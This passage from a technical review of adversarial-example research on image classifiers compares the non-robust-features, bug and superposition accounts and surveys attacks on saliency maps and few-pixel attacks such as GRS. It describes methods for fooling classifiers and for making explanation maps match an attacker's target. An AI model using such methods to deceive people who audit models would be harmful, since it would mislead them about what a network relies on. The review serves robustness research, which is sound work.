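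If two coordinates have means of 1 and 0.2 and variances of 1 and 0.01, their weights are 1/1 = 1 and 0.2/0.01 = 20. The larger weight helps accuracy because 0.2 is two standard deviations along the second coordinate, while 1 is only one standard deviation along the first. But the second coordinate is fragile, because a shift of 0.4 along it is enough to move one class's mean to the other's.

Adversarial training in this model learns the correct means but overestimates the variances. A true variance v becomes

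v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4),

where λ falls as the attacker's limit rises. (The formula is for a slightly relaxed version of the problem, which becomes equivalent to the original one in high dimensions.) With λ = 10, which corresponds to perturbations about 0.29 long, the variances become 1.19 and 0.137. The small variance grows almost fourteenfold and the large one by only 19%, so the weights change to 0.84 and 1.46.

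| Training | Weights | Accuracy | Distance from class centre to boundary | Angle between gradient and line joining the centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 and 20 | 98.7% | 0.25 | 76° |
| Adversarial | 0.84 and 1.46 | 90.8% | 0.67 | 49° |

Adversarial training more than doubles the distance to the boundary but lowers accuracy by about eight points. It also turns the gradient towards the line joining the two class centres. For images, this would make a gradient saliency map look more like the visible difference between two classes. This may help explain why the gradients of adversarially trained networks often look more meaningful to people.

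The alignment theorem compares the largest angle that each kind of training can produce over all positions of the class centres. For the variances in this example, adversarial training reduces this largest angle from 79° to 53°. In more than two dimensions, it does not necessarily reduce the angle for every pair of centres.

Another theorem traces vulnerability to a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The attacker's limit is set in ordinary ℓ2 distance, while the classifier effectively measures distance in standard deviations of the data. For a fixed total variance, the attacker can do the least damage when the data vary equally in every direction, so that the two measures agree. Real images are far from varying equally in every direction. One NeurIPS reviewer questioned how far results from such a simple setting generalise.

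### Faithful or meaningful explanations

In the two-coordinate example, a saliency map for the normally trained classifier would be bright at the second coordinate and dim at the first. The map would be accurate, and the classifier would lose about 15 points of accuracy without the second coordinate. A person might still call the map misleading, because the classes differ much more along the first coordinate.

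Ilyas and colleagues conclude from this kind of conflict that explanations can't be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people as long as networks rely on non-robust features. Methods that make saliency maps smoother or tidier may hide features that the network uses. The researchers recommend changing the training instead, so that the network learns features people can recognise.

The conclusion depends on how much networks rely on such features. The relabelling experiments show that fragile patterns can support fairly accurate classification, and that normally trained networks are sensitive to them. But the 43.7% is the accuracy of a new network, trained on images whose visible objects were associated with the wrong labels. It does not measure how much of a normal network's 95.3% accuracy comes from fragile patterns, or how much accuracy that network would lose without them. Ilyas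 and colleagues cite the overlap that Jetley and colleagues found between attack and classification directions as further evidence. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that robust and non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns.

### Few-pixel changes need their own test

All the perturbations in these relabelling experiments were dense, because the attacks limited the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ size of the change and not the number of pixels changed. The results therefore can't establish that a one-pixel or SparseFool perturbation contains a predictive feature.

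A researcher could easily adapt the experiment by changing at most 20 pixels in each CIFAR-10 image to produce a fixed target label, relabelling the images and training a new network on them. High accuracy on ordinary images would be good evidence that few-pixel attacks exploit useful patterns. A network that learned only from the visible objects would score below chance on the true labels, as happened with Nakkiran's perturbations.

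SparseFool's low transfer rates on ImageNet give some reason to expect the second outcome, though they are low partly because the algorithm stops just past the decision boundary. A low score would be harder to interpret than a high one, because the new network might learn that a bright dot in a certain place means "cat", a rule that fits the training images but never applies to ordinary photographs. The researcher could check for this by also testing the network on new images with sparse perturbations, to see whether its predictions depend on the dots or the objects.

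## Tests of how much the non-robust features account explains

The relabelling experiments do not test few-pixel changes. They also leave open how general the patterns in perturbations are and what share of successful attacks use them.

### Class information in a few pixels

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) studied the few-pixel case mathematically in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*. They analysed a network with one hidden layer, trained on mutually orthogonal images. Two images are orthogonal if the products of their corresponding pixel values sum to zero. Their results indicate that many kinds of perturbation, including changes to a few pixels, contain enough class information for a new network to generalise from. Under mild conditions, training on the perturbations also produces the same decision boundary as training on ordinary images, except in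 specific regions.

A linear classifier shows how this can happen. If training starts with all weights at zero, each step of gradient descent adds a little of class A's images to the weights and subtracts a little of class B's, so the trained weights are a mixture of training images. An attack along the weights adds or subtracts a faint copy of this mixture, and a sparse attack does the same with only the mixture's largest entries.

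Suppose someone perturbs 10,000 orthogonal images of length 1, each towards a random label, A or B, using perturbations of length 0.05, and trains a new linear classifier on the results. After one training step from zero weights, its weights are proportional to the sum of the images labelled A minus the sum of those labelled B. Because the labels are random, the original images mostly cancel, and their contribution has a length of √10,000 = 100. The perturbations all add in the same direction, so theirs has a length of 10,000 × 0.05 = 500. The new weights therefore point mostly along the old perturbation. If that perturbation changed only five pixels, the new classifier puts most of its weight on those five, and it does well on ordinary images only if those pixels predict the label.

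This linear model cannot represent adversarial bugs. Two classifiers that start with zero weights and train on the same data end up with the same weights, so any perturbation that fools one also fools the other. Nakkiran's perturbations, by contrast, fooled one real network but not another. The orthogonality assumption is also far from realistic. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but each has only 3,072 values, so at most 3,072 of them could be mutually orthogonal.

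A follow-up, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, allows any data distribution but assumes very wide two-layer networks. It proves that classifiers trained on mislabelled adversarial images make the same predictions as classifiers trained on correctly labelled ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues' deep networks fell far short of this agreement. The theory makes it plausible that few-pixel perturbations can carry class information, but it can't establish that one-pixel or SparseFool perturbations of deep networks do.

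### Other ways of learning

A pattern that helps one kind of training may be useless to another. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this with three methods that learn from images without labels:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered copies of the same image similarly.
- Masked image modelling hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in.
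- Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images.

They used Ilyas and colleagues' matching procedure to build two training sets, one matched to an adversarially trained network and the other to a normally trained one. They trained a network on each set by each method, then trained a linear classifier on the network's internal representation. They measured usefulness as the accuracy on ordinary test images divided by the accuracy the same method reaches when trained on ordinary images. The table shows some results on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs.

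| Training method | Images matched to a robust network | Images matched to a normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| Contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |

Non-robust features gave almost two thirds of normal accuracy with supervised training but very little with the other two methods. The difference was smaller on CIFAR-10, where contrastive learning scored 0.433 on the non-robust features and 0.791 on the robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning, not "real" features of the images.

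Another explanation is that the label-free methods destroy faint patterns before the network can learn them. Contrastive learning crops and recolours the images, masked modelling hides much of each image, and diffusion training adds noise. Ilyas and colleagues would expect these changes to damage fragile patterns most.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the problem also appears in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues started from random noise and built images that a contrastive network represents much like ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Contrastive learning on these images reached 60.02% accuracy, but supervised learning reached only 18.71%, even though it had the labels and could use any faint pattern. Different training methods evidently pick up different fragile patterns.

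Perturbations also transferred poorly between methods, although they transferred well between three network designs with supervised training. The poor transfer depended partly on how the attack worked. An attack on the contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%. Without the random image alterations and an extra output layer, the attack lowered it to 59.76%. Pushing the representation as far as possible from the original lowered it to 33.20%, and attacking classification directly lowered it to 0.78%.

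Li and colleagues' results limit how informative fragile patterns can be about images in general. A supervised classifier could still rely heavily on these patterns as shortcuts, even if models trained in other ways never learn them.

Their work also weakens the claim that robustness can come from the training images alone. Under attacks with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, a network trained normally on the robust images kept only 8.24% accuracy, compared with 20.76% when they also randomly flipped, cropped and recoloured the images during training.

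### Fragile parts of visible patterns

Non-robust features may look meaningless but still be related to what people see. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon distinguish two possible sources of these features. A network might use artefacts of the dataset that have nothing to do with the visible object, or it might respond to small parts of a visible pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose, which an attacker can alter without changing the dog's overall appearance.

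To test whether networks use fragile parts of visible patterns, they combined two of Ilyas and colleagues' constructions. They trained networks on relabelled adversarial images, so that only fragile patterns predicted the correct class. They then tested these networks on images matched to adversarially trained networks, in which only robust patterns should be informative. If the fragile patterns were artefacts unrelated to the visible patterns, the networks should do no better than chance on these images.

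| Training images or baseline | CIFAR-10, ordinary test images | CIFAR-10, robust patterns only | ImageNet-9, ordinary test images | ImageNet-9, robust patterns only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random targets | 46.8% | 21.4–23.4% | 49.2% | 24.3–31.4% |
| Fixed targets | 21.9% | 11.1–14.3% | 38.3% | 21.8–24.4% |
| Chance | 10% | 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The ranges cover test sets made with networks of different robustness. ImageNet-9 uses Ilyas and colleagues' nine broad classes.

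The fixed-target results are again easier to interpret. The fixed-target network was still right about twice as often as chance on ImageNet-9, but barely more often than chance on CIFAR-10. Springer and colleagues treat these accuracies as lower bounds because learning from the visible objects in the training set would lead the network to wrong answers.

The result depends on the test images containing no fragile patterns, which the matching procedure can't guarantee. But if preserving the robust patterns brings fragile ones back, that would be evidence that the two are entangled.

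Entanglement may also explain why images matched to a slightly robust network transfer better than images matched to a normal one. A normally trained network correctly classified 79.9% of CIFAR-10 images matched to a very slightly robust network, but 58.3% of those matched to another normal network. Two normal networks might both recognise dogs while using different small details. A slightly robust network has to use larger parts of the pattern, which other networks are more likely to use too. Targeted perturbations made for slightly robust networks also transferred to normal networks much better than those made for normal networks, which is consistent with this explanation.

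If the non-robust features account is right, a perturbation that looks like noise can still alter features connected to the visible object. People therefore can't reliably judge by eye whether a perturbation contains a useful pattern.

### Measuring bugs with an ensemble

Nakkiran proved that an attack can produce perturbations without transferable features, but he had to design the attack to do so. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, asked how often ordinary PGD attacks do the same thing. They assume that networks of the same design, trained on the same data, learn mostly the same predictive patterns. Their measure works as follows:

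1. Train the network to be attacked, and four more networks that differ only in their random starting weights.
2. Attack the original network and keep the images whose label changes.
3. Average the four other networks' class probabilities, both for the original image and for the altered one.
4. Compute the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two averages. This distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge.
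5. Divide by the average distance between ordinary images of the two classes involved.

A result near 1 means that, for the other networks, the altered image differs from the original about as much as an ordinary image of the new class does. A result near 0 means that the perturbation hardly affected those networks, and Crawford and colleagues classify such a perturbation as an adversarial bug.

Even their loosest cut-off, 0.10, is strict. Suppose the ensemble's probability for the original class falls from 90% to 80%, with the rest going to the new class, and ordinary images of each class get 95% for the right class. The measure is then about 0.14 (taking the distance in its usual square-root form), so the perturbation would not count as a bug, even though the other networks still confidently give the right label.

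The table shows accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and, in brackets, the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10. Adversarial training used changes of up to 8 steps on the 255-step scale.

| Largest change per value (steps) | Normal training | Adversarial training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% (64.3%) | – | 79.1% (27.8%) |
| 3 | 3.7% (39.6%) | – | 7.5% (16.2%) |
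| 5 | 0.7% (14.5%) | 78.8% (42.8%) | 0.7% (3.8%) |
| 8 | 0.7% (0.2%) | 61.6% (36.6%) | 0.6% (0.2%) |
| 16 | – | 14.2% (24.5%) | – |
| 32 | – | 1.4% (3.5%) | – |

For the normally trained network, the share of bugs fell from 64.3% to almost zero as the attack grew stronger. The share fell similarly on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, from 34.7% at 3 steps to 1.2% at 16.

These are shares of successful attacks, and attacks succeed much more often with 3 steps than with 1. The number of bugs therefore rose at first, from about a fifth of all CIFAR-10 test images to more than a third, before falling.

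Crawford and colleagues infer that strong attacks switch to manipulating predictive patterns, but their measure evaluates the whole perturbation, so it can't show which part changed the label. PGD keeps pushing an image towards the target class after its label has changed. A bug might therefore be enough to fool the attacked network early on, and later steps might then add patterns that affect other networks. The small share of bugs at 8 steps shows that strong perturbations nearly always contain something that other networks respond to, but not that it was necessary to change the label.

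A pattern could also predict the label in the data even though only the attacked network happened to learn it. The measure would count a perturbation of this pattern as a bug.

Two further experiments suggest that this isn't what usually happens with the most extreme non-transferable perturbations. Crawford and colleagues made these with Nakkiran's method and then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. The new network's accuracy on ordinary images was 33.4% when it was trained on images with standard perturbations and 7.8%, which is below chance, when it was trained on images with non-transferable ones.

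The other experiment applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to the adversarial images. The networks had seen the same kinds of changes in training, so any pattern they had learned should mostly survive them. Afterwards, 95.1% of the ordinary adversarial images kept the target label. Only 3.9% of the non-transferable images did, and 85.7% reverted to the true label. Both kinds of perturbation could change each value by up to 16 steps, so the size limit doesn't explain the difference.

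### Removing bugs without changing features

If bugs and non-robust features are different weaknesses, it should be possible to reduce one without the other. Sharpness-aware training, which adjusts the weights so that the loss stays low when they change slightly, seems to do this. At 3 steps, it reduced the share of bugs among successful attacks from 39.6% to 16.2%.

Crawford and colleagues then used the ensemble's gradients to find the smallest perturbation that altered shared patterns enough to cause a misclassification. The average ℓ2 size was 0.38 for both the normal and sharpness-aware networks, and 1.61 for the adversarially trained one. Sharpness-aware training therefore removed many bugs without making the shared patterns less fragile. This is the best evidence in their work that the distinction between bugs and shared patterns is more than a choice of cut-off.

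They also looked at networks trained normally on images matched to a robust network. At 8 steps, such a network kept only 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Bugs do not explain the gap, because only 9.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10. The network seems to have relearned fragile patterns from images intended to exclude them. This supports Springer and colleagues' view that robust patterns contain fragile parts, and means that a pattern's fragility depends partly on how a network processes it.

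Crawford and colleagues used dense ℓ∞ attacks on convolutional networks in all their main tests, so the percentages can't be applied to one-pixel or other sparse attacks. The same measure would work on those attacks, though.

### Features that share dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) suggests that superposition, a way for networks to store features, could also explain adversarial examples. A hidden layer represents an image as a list of numbers, and a feature may correspond to a direction in the space of these lists. A layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles. In superposition, the layer stores more features by letting their directions overlap, which works reasonably well as long as few of them are active at once.

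The cost is interference. If a layer contains features with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on along directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length 1, then reading off feature 1 gives

a₁ + a₂(v₁·v₂) + a₃(v₁·v₃) + …

Every term after a₁ comes from another feature whose direction overlaps with v₁. Suppose 100 other features each overlap with v₁ by 0.1, and an attack can change every feature by 0.05. Changing feature 1 shifts the reading by only 0.05, but changing the other 100 shifts it by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. This applies Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about many tiny pixel changes to hidden features.

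In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea in toy models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. These models store more features when the features are active less often, so the researchers could control the amount of superposition. They measured vulnerability by how much a small perturbation increased the reconstruction error.

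In a repeat of a toy-model experiment by Elhage and colleagues, the correlation between the number of features per dimension and vulnerability to attacks calculated from the model's known structure was about 0.99. With a standard gradient attack, vulnerability still generally rose with superposition, but it dropped where the model had arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, and the average overlap between features in an ordinary model was about twice that in a robust one.

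These models have no classes, so the near-perfect correlation concerns reconstruction errors, not changed labels. Making features rarer also changes the test data. The effect of adversarial training is useful additional evidence because the researchers could compare models trained on equally rare features.

### Evidence from real networks

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden layers of ImageNet ResNet-18s, because the features in a real network can't be counted directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of active features. Its errors should be larger when many features overlap, which is called superposition. At the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the layers of adversarially trained networks more accurately than those of normally trained ones, which suggests that adversarially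 trained networks use less superposition.

Gorton and Lewis say they have no other explanation for this result, but one possibility is that adversarial training makes a layer's activity vary along fewer directions, which would make it easier to reconstruct however much its features overlap. They acknowledge that their measures are indirect and that they can't estimate how much of the vulnerability superposition causes.

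Adversarial images also activated more of the autoencoders' features. In the last stage of ResNet-18, the average number of active features rose from 126 for ordinary images to 351 under PGD, which fits the idea that an attack disturbs many overlapping features together. But under FGSM the average rose only to 128, so an attack does not need to activate many more features in that layer.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, began with artificial classifiers for which they could recalculate the true label after every attack. When a classifier could represent the evidence for its classes in as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Attacks succeeded when it had to compress that evidence into fewer dimensions, and adding classes without adding dimensions made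 it less robust.

The attacks closely matched the direction the theory predicted, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it seems because these classifiers are linear. The theory's formula for the best perturbation is the gradient of one class's score minus another's, and a gradient attack on any linear classifier should find roughly that direction, with or without superposition.

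Their transfer experiment is more informative. When the evidence for different classes was independent, separately trained classifiers arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the data linked all the classes in a fixed pattern, the classifiers arranged their features almost identically, and 98% transferred. Shared patterns in the data can therefore cause transfer by leading networks to overlap the same features.

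Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the final class scores. They used the overlap between classes in the final weights to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and target ones. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured effects on CIFAR-10.

| Dimensions for ten classes | Correlation | Ordinary accuracy |
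|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

In two dimensions, a change that favours one class over another almost always affects the rest in a predictable way, so the high correlation is partly a result of having so few dimensions. The correlation was weak with ten dimensions, where the network was most accurate. Even in networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions they used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

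These experiments test overlap between classes in the last layer. Features could also interfere with each other in earlier layers, and that interference might matter more in an accurate network. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

Superposition can be compatible with the non-robust features account. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can learn from relabelled adversarial images because the perturbations activate combinations of useful features. Stevinson and colleagues add that the same feature could be robust or fragile depending on how a network arranges it. That could explain why Crawford and colleagues' networks became fragile again when trained on robust images.

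### What the accounts predict

Tests of these accounts after 2019 mostly used dense perturbations made for single images. Only Kumano and colleagues address changes to a few pixels, and none of the experiments above uses universal perturbations. But the accounts imply different results for both kinds of perturbation.

| Account | Few-pixel perturbations | Universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | A new network can learn to classify ordinary images from them | Other networks often give the same new label |
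| Adversarial bugs | They rarely fool other networks, and small shifts often undo them | The pattern works on one network and fails on others |
| Superposition | They work best when one pixel affects many overlapping features | The pattern transfers if networks arrange their features similarly |

Many sparse perturbations look more like bugs than non-robust features. SparseFool's perturbations transferred little better than random changes, and most of Vargas and Su's successful one-pixel changes stopped working when moved to a neighbouring pixel. However, Crawford and colleagues' results suggest that bugs should be most common in attacks that stop as soon as the label changes. Zhong and Liu's perturbations, which used a fixed budget of 20 pixels, transferred more often. Applying the ensemble measure at several pixel budgets would show whether the share of bugs in sparse attacks falls as the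 budget grows, as it does in dense attacks.

Superposition makes a less definite prediction for sparse attacks. In the example with 100 overlapping features, an attacker who could change only one feature would gain ten times as much by changing the target feature as by changing any other. Interference mainly helps attacks that can change many features. But a single pixel can affect many hidden features, so a large change to it might still exploit their overlap. Testing this would require measuring which hidden features a successful few-pixel change activates.

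Universal perturbations are harder to explain as bugs because they transfer so well. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of robustness research, treats universal perturbations and the small set of directions shared by many attacks as signs that classifiers mainly exploit simple, brittle features. But Zhang and colleagues' sea-lion pattern almost never produced the label "sea lion" on three other networks, although those networks mislabelled many of the altered images. A pattern that predicts sea lions in ordinary photographs should have moved more of the altered images towards that label.

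Superposition could explain why one pattern works on many images. If a layer responds roughly linearly, the pattern shifts each feature's reading by about the same amount whatever the image contains. Networks that arrange their features differently could then give different wrong labels, as happened with the sea-lion pattern. Because the account can explain different results on different networks, it is hard to refute with transfer rates alone. A stricter test would use Stevinson and colleagues' method to predict from a network's final weights which other class scores a targeted universal pattern will raise, then check the predictions by applying the pattern to new images.

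## Stress tests of saliency maps and other input-space explanations

An attacker can leave a network's prediction alone and change its explanation instead. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for perturbations too faint to see that keep the predicted label but give the image a very different saliency map. They attacked plain gradient maps for SqueezeNet, an ImageNet network, and two other kinds of map:

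- Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a reference image, such as the average image, to the real one.
- DeepLIFT compares the activity of the network's units with their activity on a reference image, and traces the differences back to the pixels.

The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. One dimmed the brightest pixels of the saliency map, another moved the map's centre of mass, and a third brightened a chosen region of the map. In one example, the bright area moved from a trailer truck to the cloud above it, but the network still gave the right label.

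Across 512 images, the attacks never changed the label and hardly changed the network's confidence. They disrupted the maps far more than random noise of the same size did, but the noise also had a large effect. After noise was added, fewer than 300 of a map's 1,000 brightest pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average. This count exaggerates the damage because a pixel counts as lost even if the one beside it is now bright. The noise hardly changed the overall shape of the maps. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

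These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a saliency map shows what a network relies on. Reliance is an average over ordinary images, so an invisible change to one image can't alter it. If that change moves the map's highlight from the truck to the cloud, at least one map must misrepresent reliance. As Ghorbani and colleagues point out, both maps can still accurately describe sensitivity, because each gives the correct gradient at its own image.

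### Curvature and smoothing

The input gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere, so no perturbation can change its gradient saliency map. In a nonlinear network, a small perturbation δ changes the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian matrix with respect to the input.

Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with a model that applies one curved function to a weighted sum of the pixels. If every pixel moves slightly in the direction of its weight's sign, the relative change in the gradient grows with the number of pixels. But every entry of the gradient changes by the same factor, and Ghorbani and colleagues divide each map by its total, so this model's finished map would not change. Moving the map's bright area takes at least two units with different weights. If a perturbation switches one unit off and the other on, the bright area moves from the first unit's inputs to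 the second's.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made the map match a target of their choice. Their attack adjusts the altered image x′ to minimise

‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where x is the original image, h gives the map, t is the target map and g gives the network's outputs. The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second keeps the outputs nearly constant, and γ sets the balance between them. One target was a line of text stating that someone had manipulated the explanation.

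They tested six explanation methods on a VGG-16 network, with 100 ImageNet pictures for each. They altered each picture so that its map would match the map of another randomly chosen picture, so a dog could end up with the map of a cat. The altered maps closely resembled their targets, no predicted label changed, and the median change in the outputs was about 0.001. Keeping the outputs nearly constant is a stricter test than keeping only the label, because a large shift in the class scores could justify a change in the map.

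Their explanation is geometric. All images with the same class score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short move along it turns the gradient a lot without changing the score. For example, moving 1 unit along a circle of radius 5 turns the perpendicular by about 11 degrees, while the same move along a circle of radius 0.5 turns it by about 115 degrees.

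The surfaces of a ReLU network have sharp kinks, so Dombrowski and colleagues analyse a smoothed network that replaces each ReLU with the softplus function, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)), which rounds off the kink at zero. They scale the gradient to length 1 and prove that it changes by at most βC times the distance travelled along the surface, where C depends on the network's weights. A smaller β makes the kinks rounder and lowers the maximum amount by which an attacker can change the map.

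This suggests a remedy that needs no retraining. The original network makes the prediction, but the map comes from a copy with softplus units and a β of around 1. Lowering β this way recovered the original maps from manipulated images. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps still had some effect but reproduced their targets much less closely.

An older method, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a single-unit network, smoothing with softplus is equivalent to SmoothGrad with infinitely many copies and a particular kind of noise. Softplus smoothing also takes less computation, since SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 copies.

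A smoothed saliency map is more stable because it shows the gradient of the softplus copy rather than that of the network that made the prediction. It may still be a useful summary of how the original network behaves near the image, but it can hide a weakness that an attacker could exploit at the image itself.

### Unstable methods and unstable networks

Either the explanation method or the network might cause an unstable map. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that existing tests of attribution methods largely ignore differences in the network's outputs. A method may therefore score poorly for correctly showing that the network treats two similar-looking images differently. They propose a new definition of similar inputs and use a generative network to produce inputs that meet it.

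*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that a claim of stability is meaningful only if it names the explanation method. For example, if fine-tuning a medical classifier left its accuracy unchanged but moved the bright areas in its Grad-CAM maps, that alone would not show that the network now uses different evidence. Ghorbani and colleagues' tests support this argument because integrated gradients was more resistant to attack even though they attacked the same network each time.

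Stability guarantees are still mostly future work. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls gradient-based attributions intrinsically fragile. It suggests certifying maps, as researchers already do for predictions, by proving that no perturbation within a given limit can change the map by more than a stated amount.

### Tiny changes and full-range changes

Even a perfectly stable gradient can be a poor guide to what happens when a pixel changes from black to white. Suppose a class score depends on two grey pixels, p and q, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

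score = 5 × min(p, 0.1) + 2q.

The effect of p saturates. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.5 to the score, and raising it further adds nothing.

| Image | Pixel | Gradient | Effect of changing the pixel fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pixels black | p | 5 | +0.5 |
| Both pixels black | q | 2 | +2 |
| Both pixels white | p | 0 | −0.5 |
| Both pixels white | q | 2 | −2 |

In the black image, the gradient ranks p above q, although whitening q has four times the effect. In the white image, the gradient misses p entirely. The gradient is exactly right for a dense attack that changes each black pixel by 0.01, since p adds 0.05 and q adds 0.02. The same map can therefore be accurate for dense perturbations but misleading for sparse ones.

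*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) limits how wrong the gradient can be when it is used to predict how recolouring one pixel will change the margin, which is the right class's score minus its closest rival's. The error is at most 1.5λ, where λ is the fastest rate at which the gradient at that pixel can change. For example, if the gradient predicts that a new colour will lower the margin by 2, and λ is 4, the error can be as large as 6, so the margin could fall by as much as 8 or rise by as much as 4. The limit applies only roughly to ReLU networks because of their kinks, so the researchers also measured the errors directly.

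### When the gradient predicts real pixel effects

Researchers ran a search for few-pixel attacks on 12 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet networks, and stopped it partway on images where it had not yet fooled the network. They set each pixel the search had not changed to the extreme colour indicated by the gradient and measured how much the margin fell. They restored each pixel the search had changed to its original colour and measured how much of the attack's progress this undid.

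The table compares the order of these true effects with the order the gradient predicted. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other.

| Networks | Gain from a new pixel | Contribution of a changed pixel |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, four convolutional networks trained against ℓ∞ changes | 0.22 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.25 |
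| CIFAR-10, one transformer trained against ℓ∞ changes | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10, four networks trained against ℓ2 changes | 0.11 to 0.27 | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, two networks trained against Sparse-PGD | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 |
| ImageNet, standard | −0.17 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet, four networks trained against ℓ∞ changes | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 |

On ImageNet, the gradient predicted fairly well how much an already changed pixel contributed to the attack, but very poorly how much changing another pixel would add. Changing the highest-ranked new pixels could even weaken the attack. On one robust ResNet-50, the gradient predicted that the top 0.1% of new pixels would each lower the margin by 0.079 on average, but they raised it by 0.053. The network was also least linear at the pixels with the largest gradients.

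The pattern did not hold for the four convolutional CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ changes, where the gradient generally ranked unchanged pixels at least as well as changed ones. Saturation can't explain the difference either, because it makes both predictions inaccurate in the two-pixel example. The search may contribute, since it kept the changed pixels because they helped, whereas most of the roughly 50,000 unchanged pixels in an ImageNet picture do almost nothing and their order is hard to predict.

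A standard saliency map is closer to the ranking of new pixels, because it scores pixels by what a change would do. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value, or by its difference from a reference, gives a map closer to the ranking of changed pixels. That fits Gopinath and colleagues' finding that this multiplication helped identify pixels that could change a label on their own. However, the correlations come from partly attacked images, so they may differ on ordinary photographs.

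The researchers used these measurements to design an attack called GRS. It uses the gradient to propose which pixels to swap and what colours to give them, then keeps a swap only if a forward pass confirms that it reduces the loss. Without this check, the attack's failure rate rose by 9 to 29 percentage points. GRS beat Sparse-AutoAttack or came within one point of it in 17 of 18 main tests, with less than half the maximum computation.

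GRS also lowers some earlier robustness estimates. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with Sparse-PGD and TRADES, accuracy under changes to 20 pixels was 61.3% with Sparse-AutoAttack, 58.0% with GRS, and 56.3% when success by either attack counted. Under changes to 50 pixels, the robust ImageNet transformer had 26.4% accuracy, while the robust convolutional networks had 4.0% to 7.7%. This is further evidence that transformers may be harder to fool by changing a few pixels, though it again comes from a single ImageNet transformer.

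The negative correlations for the two networks trained against Sparse-PGD suggest that gradient attacks did so badly on them because the networks' gradients tend to favour the wrong pixels. A saliency map drawn from these gradients would mislead anyone looking for the few-pixel changes that matter, even though the networks are unusually resistant to such changes.

### Classifying from 5% of the pixels

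In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) kept a few pixels and masked the rest, instead of changing a few. They masked a pixel by replacing it with the average value over all images. Their method repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal least reduces the network's confidence in its prediction. For ImageNet, they used a faster version that uses gradients to choose many pixels at once.

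On CIFAR-10, networks could keep their original answer with at least 99% confidence when given, on average, less than 5% of the pixels (about 51 of 1,024). The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 95.2% |
| Full | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Full | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
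| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

Carter and colleagues use "overinterpretation" to describe a network finding strong evidence for a class in pixels that look meaningless to people. Four people who tried to classify images from such pixels were right only 19.2% of the time. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.1% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence. These pixels were often near the image border. In a picture of a pizza they lay along the plate and the table, and in one of a panda they included the bamboo.

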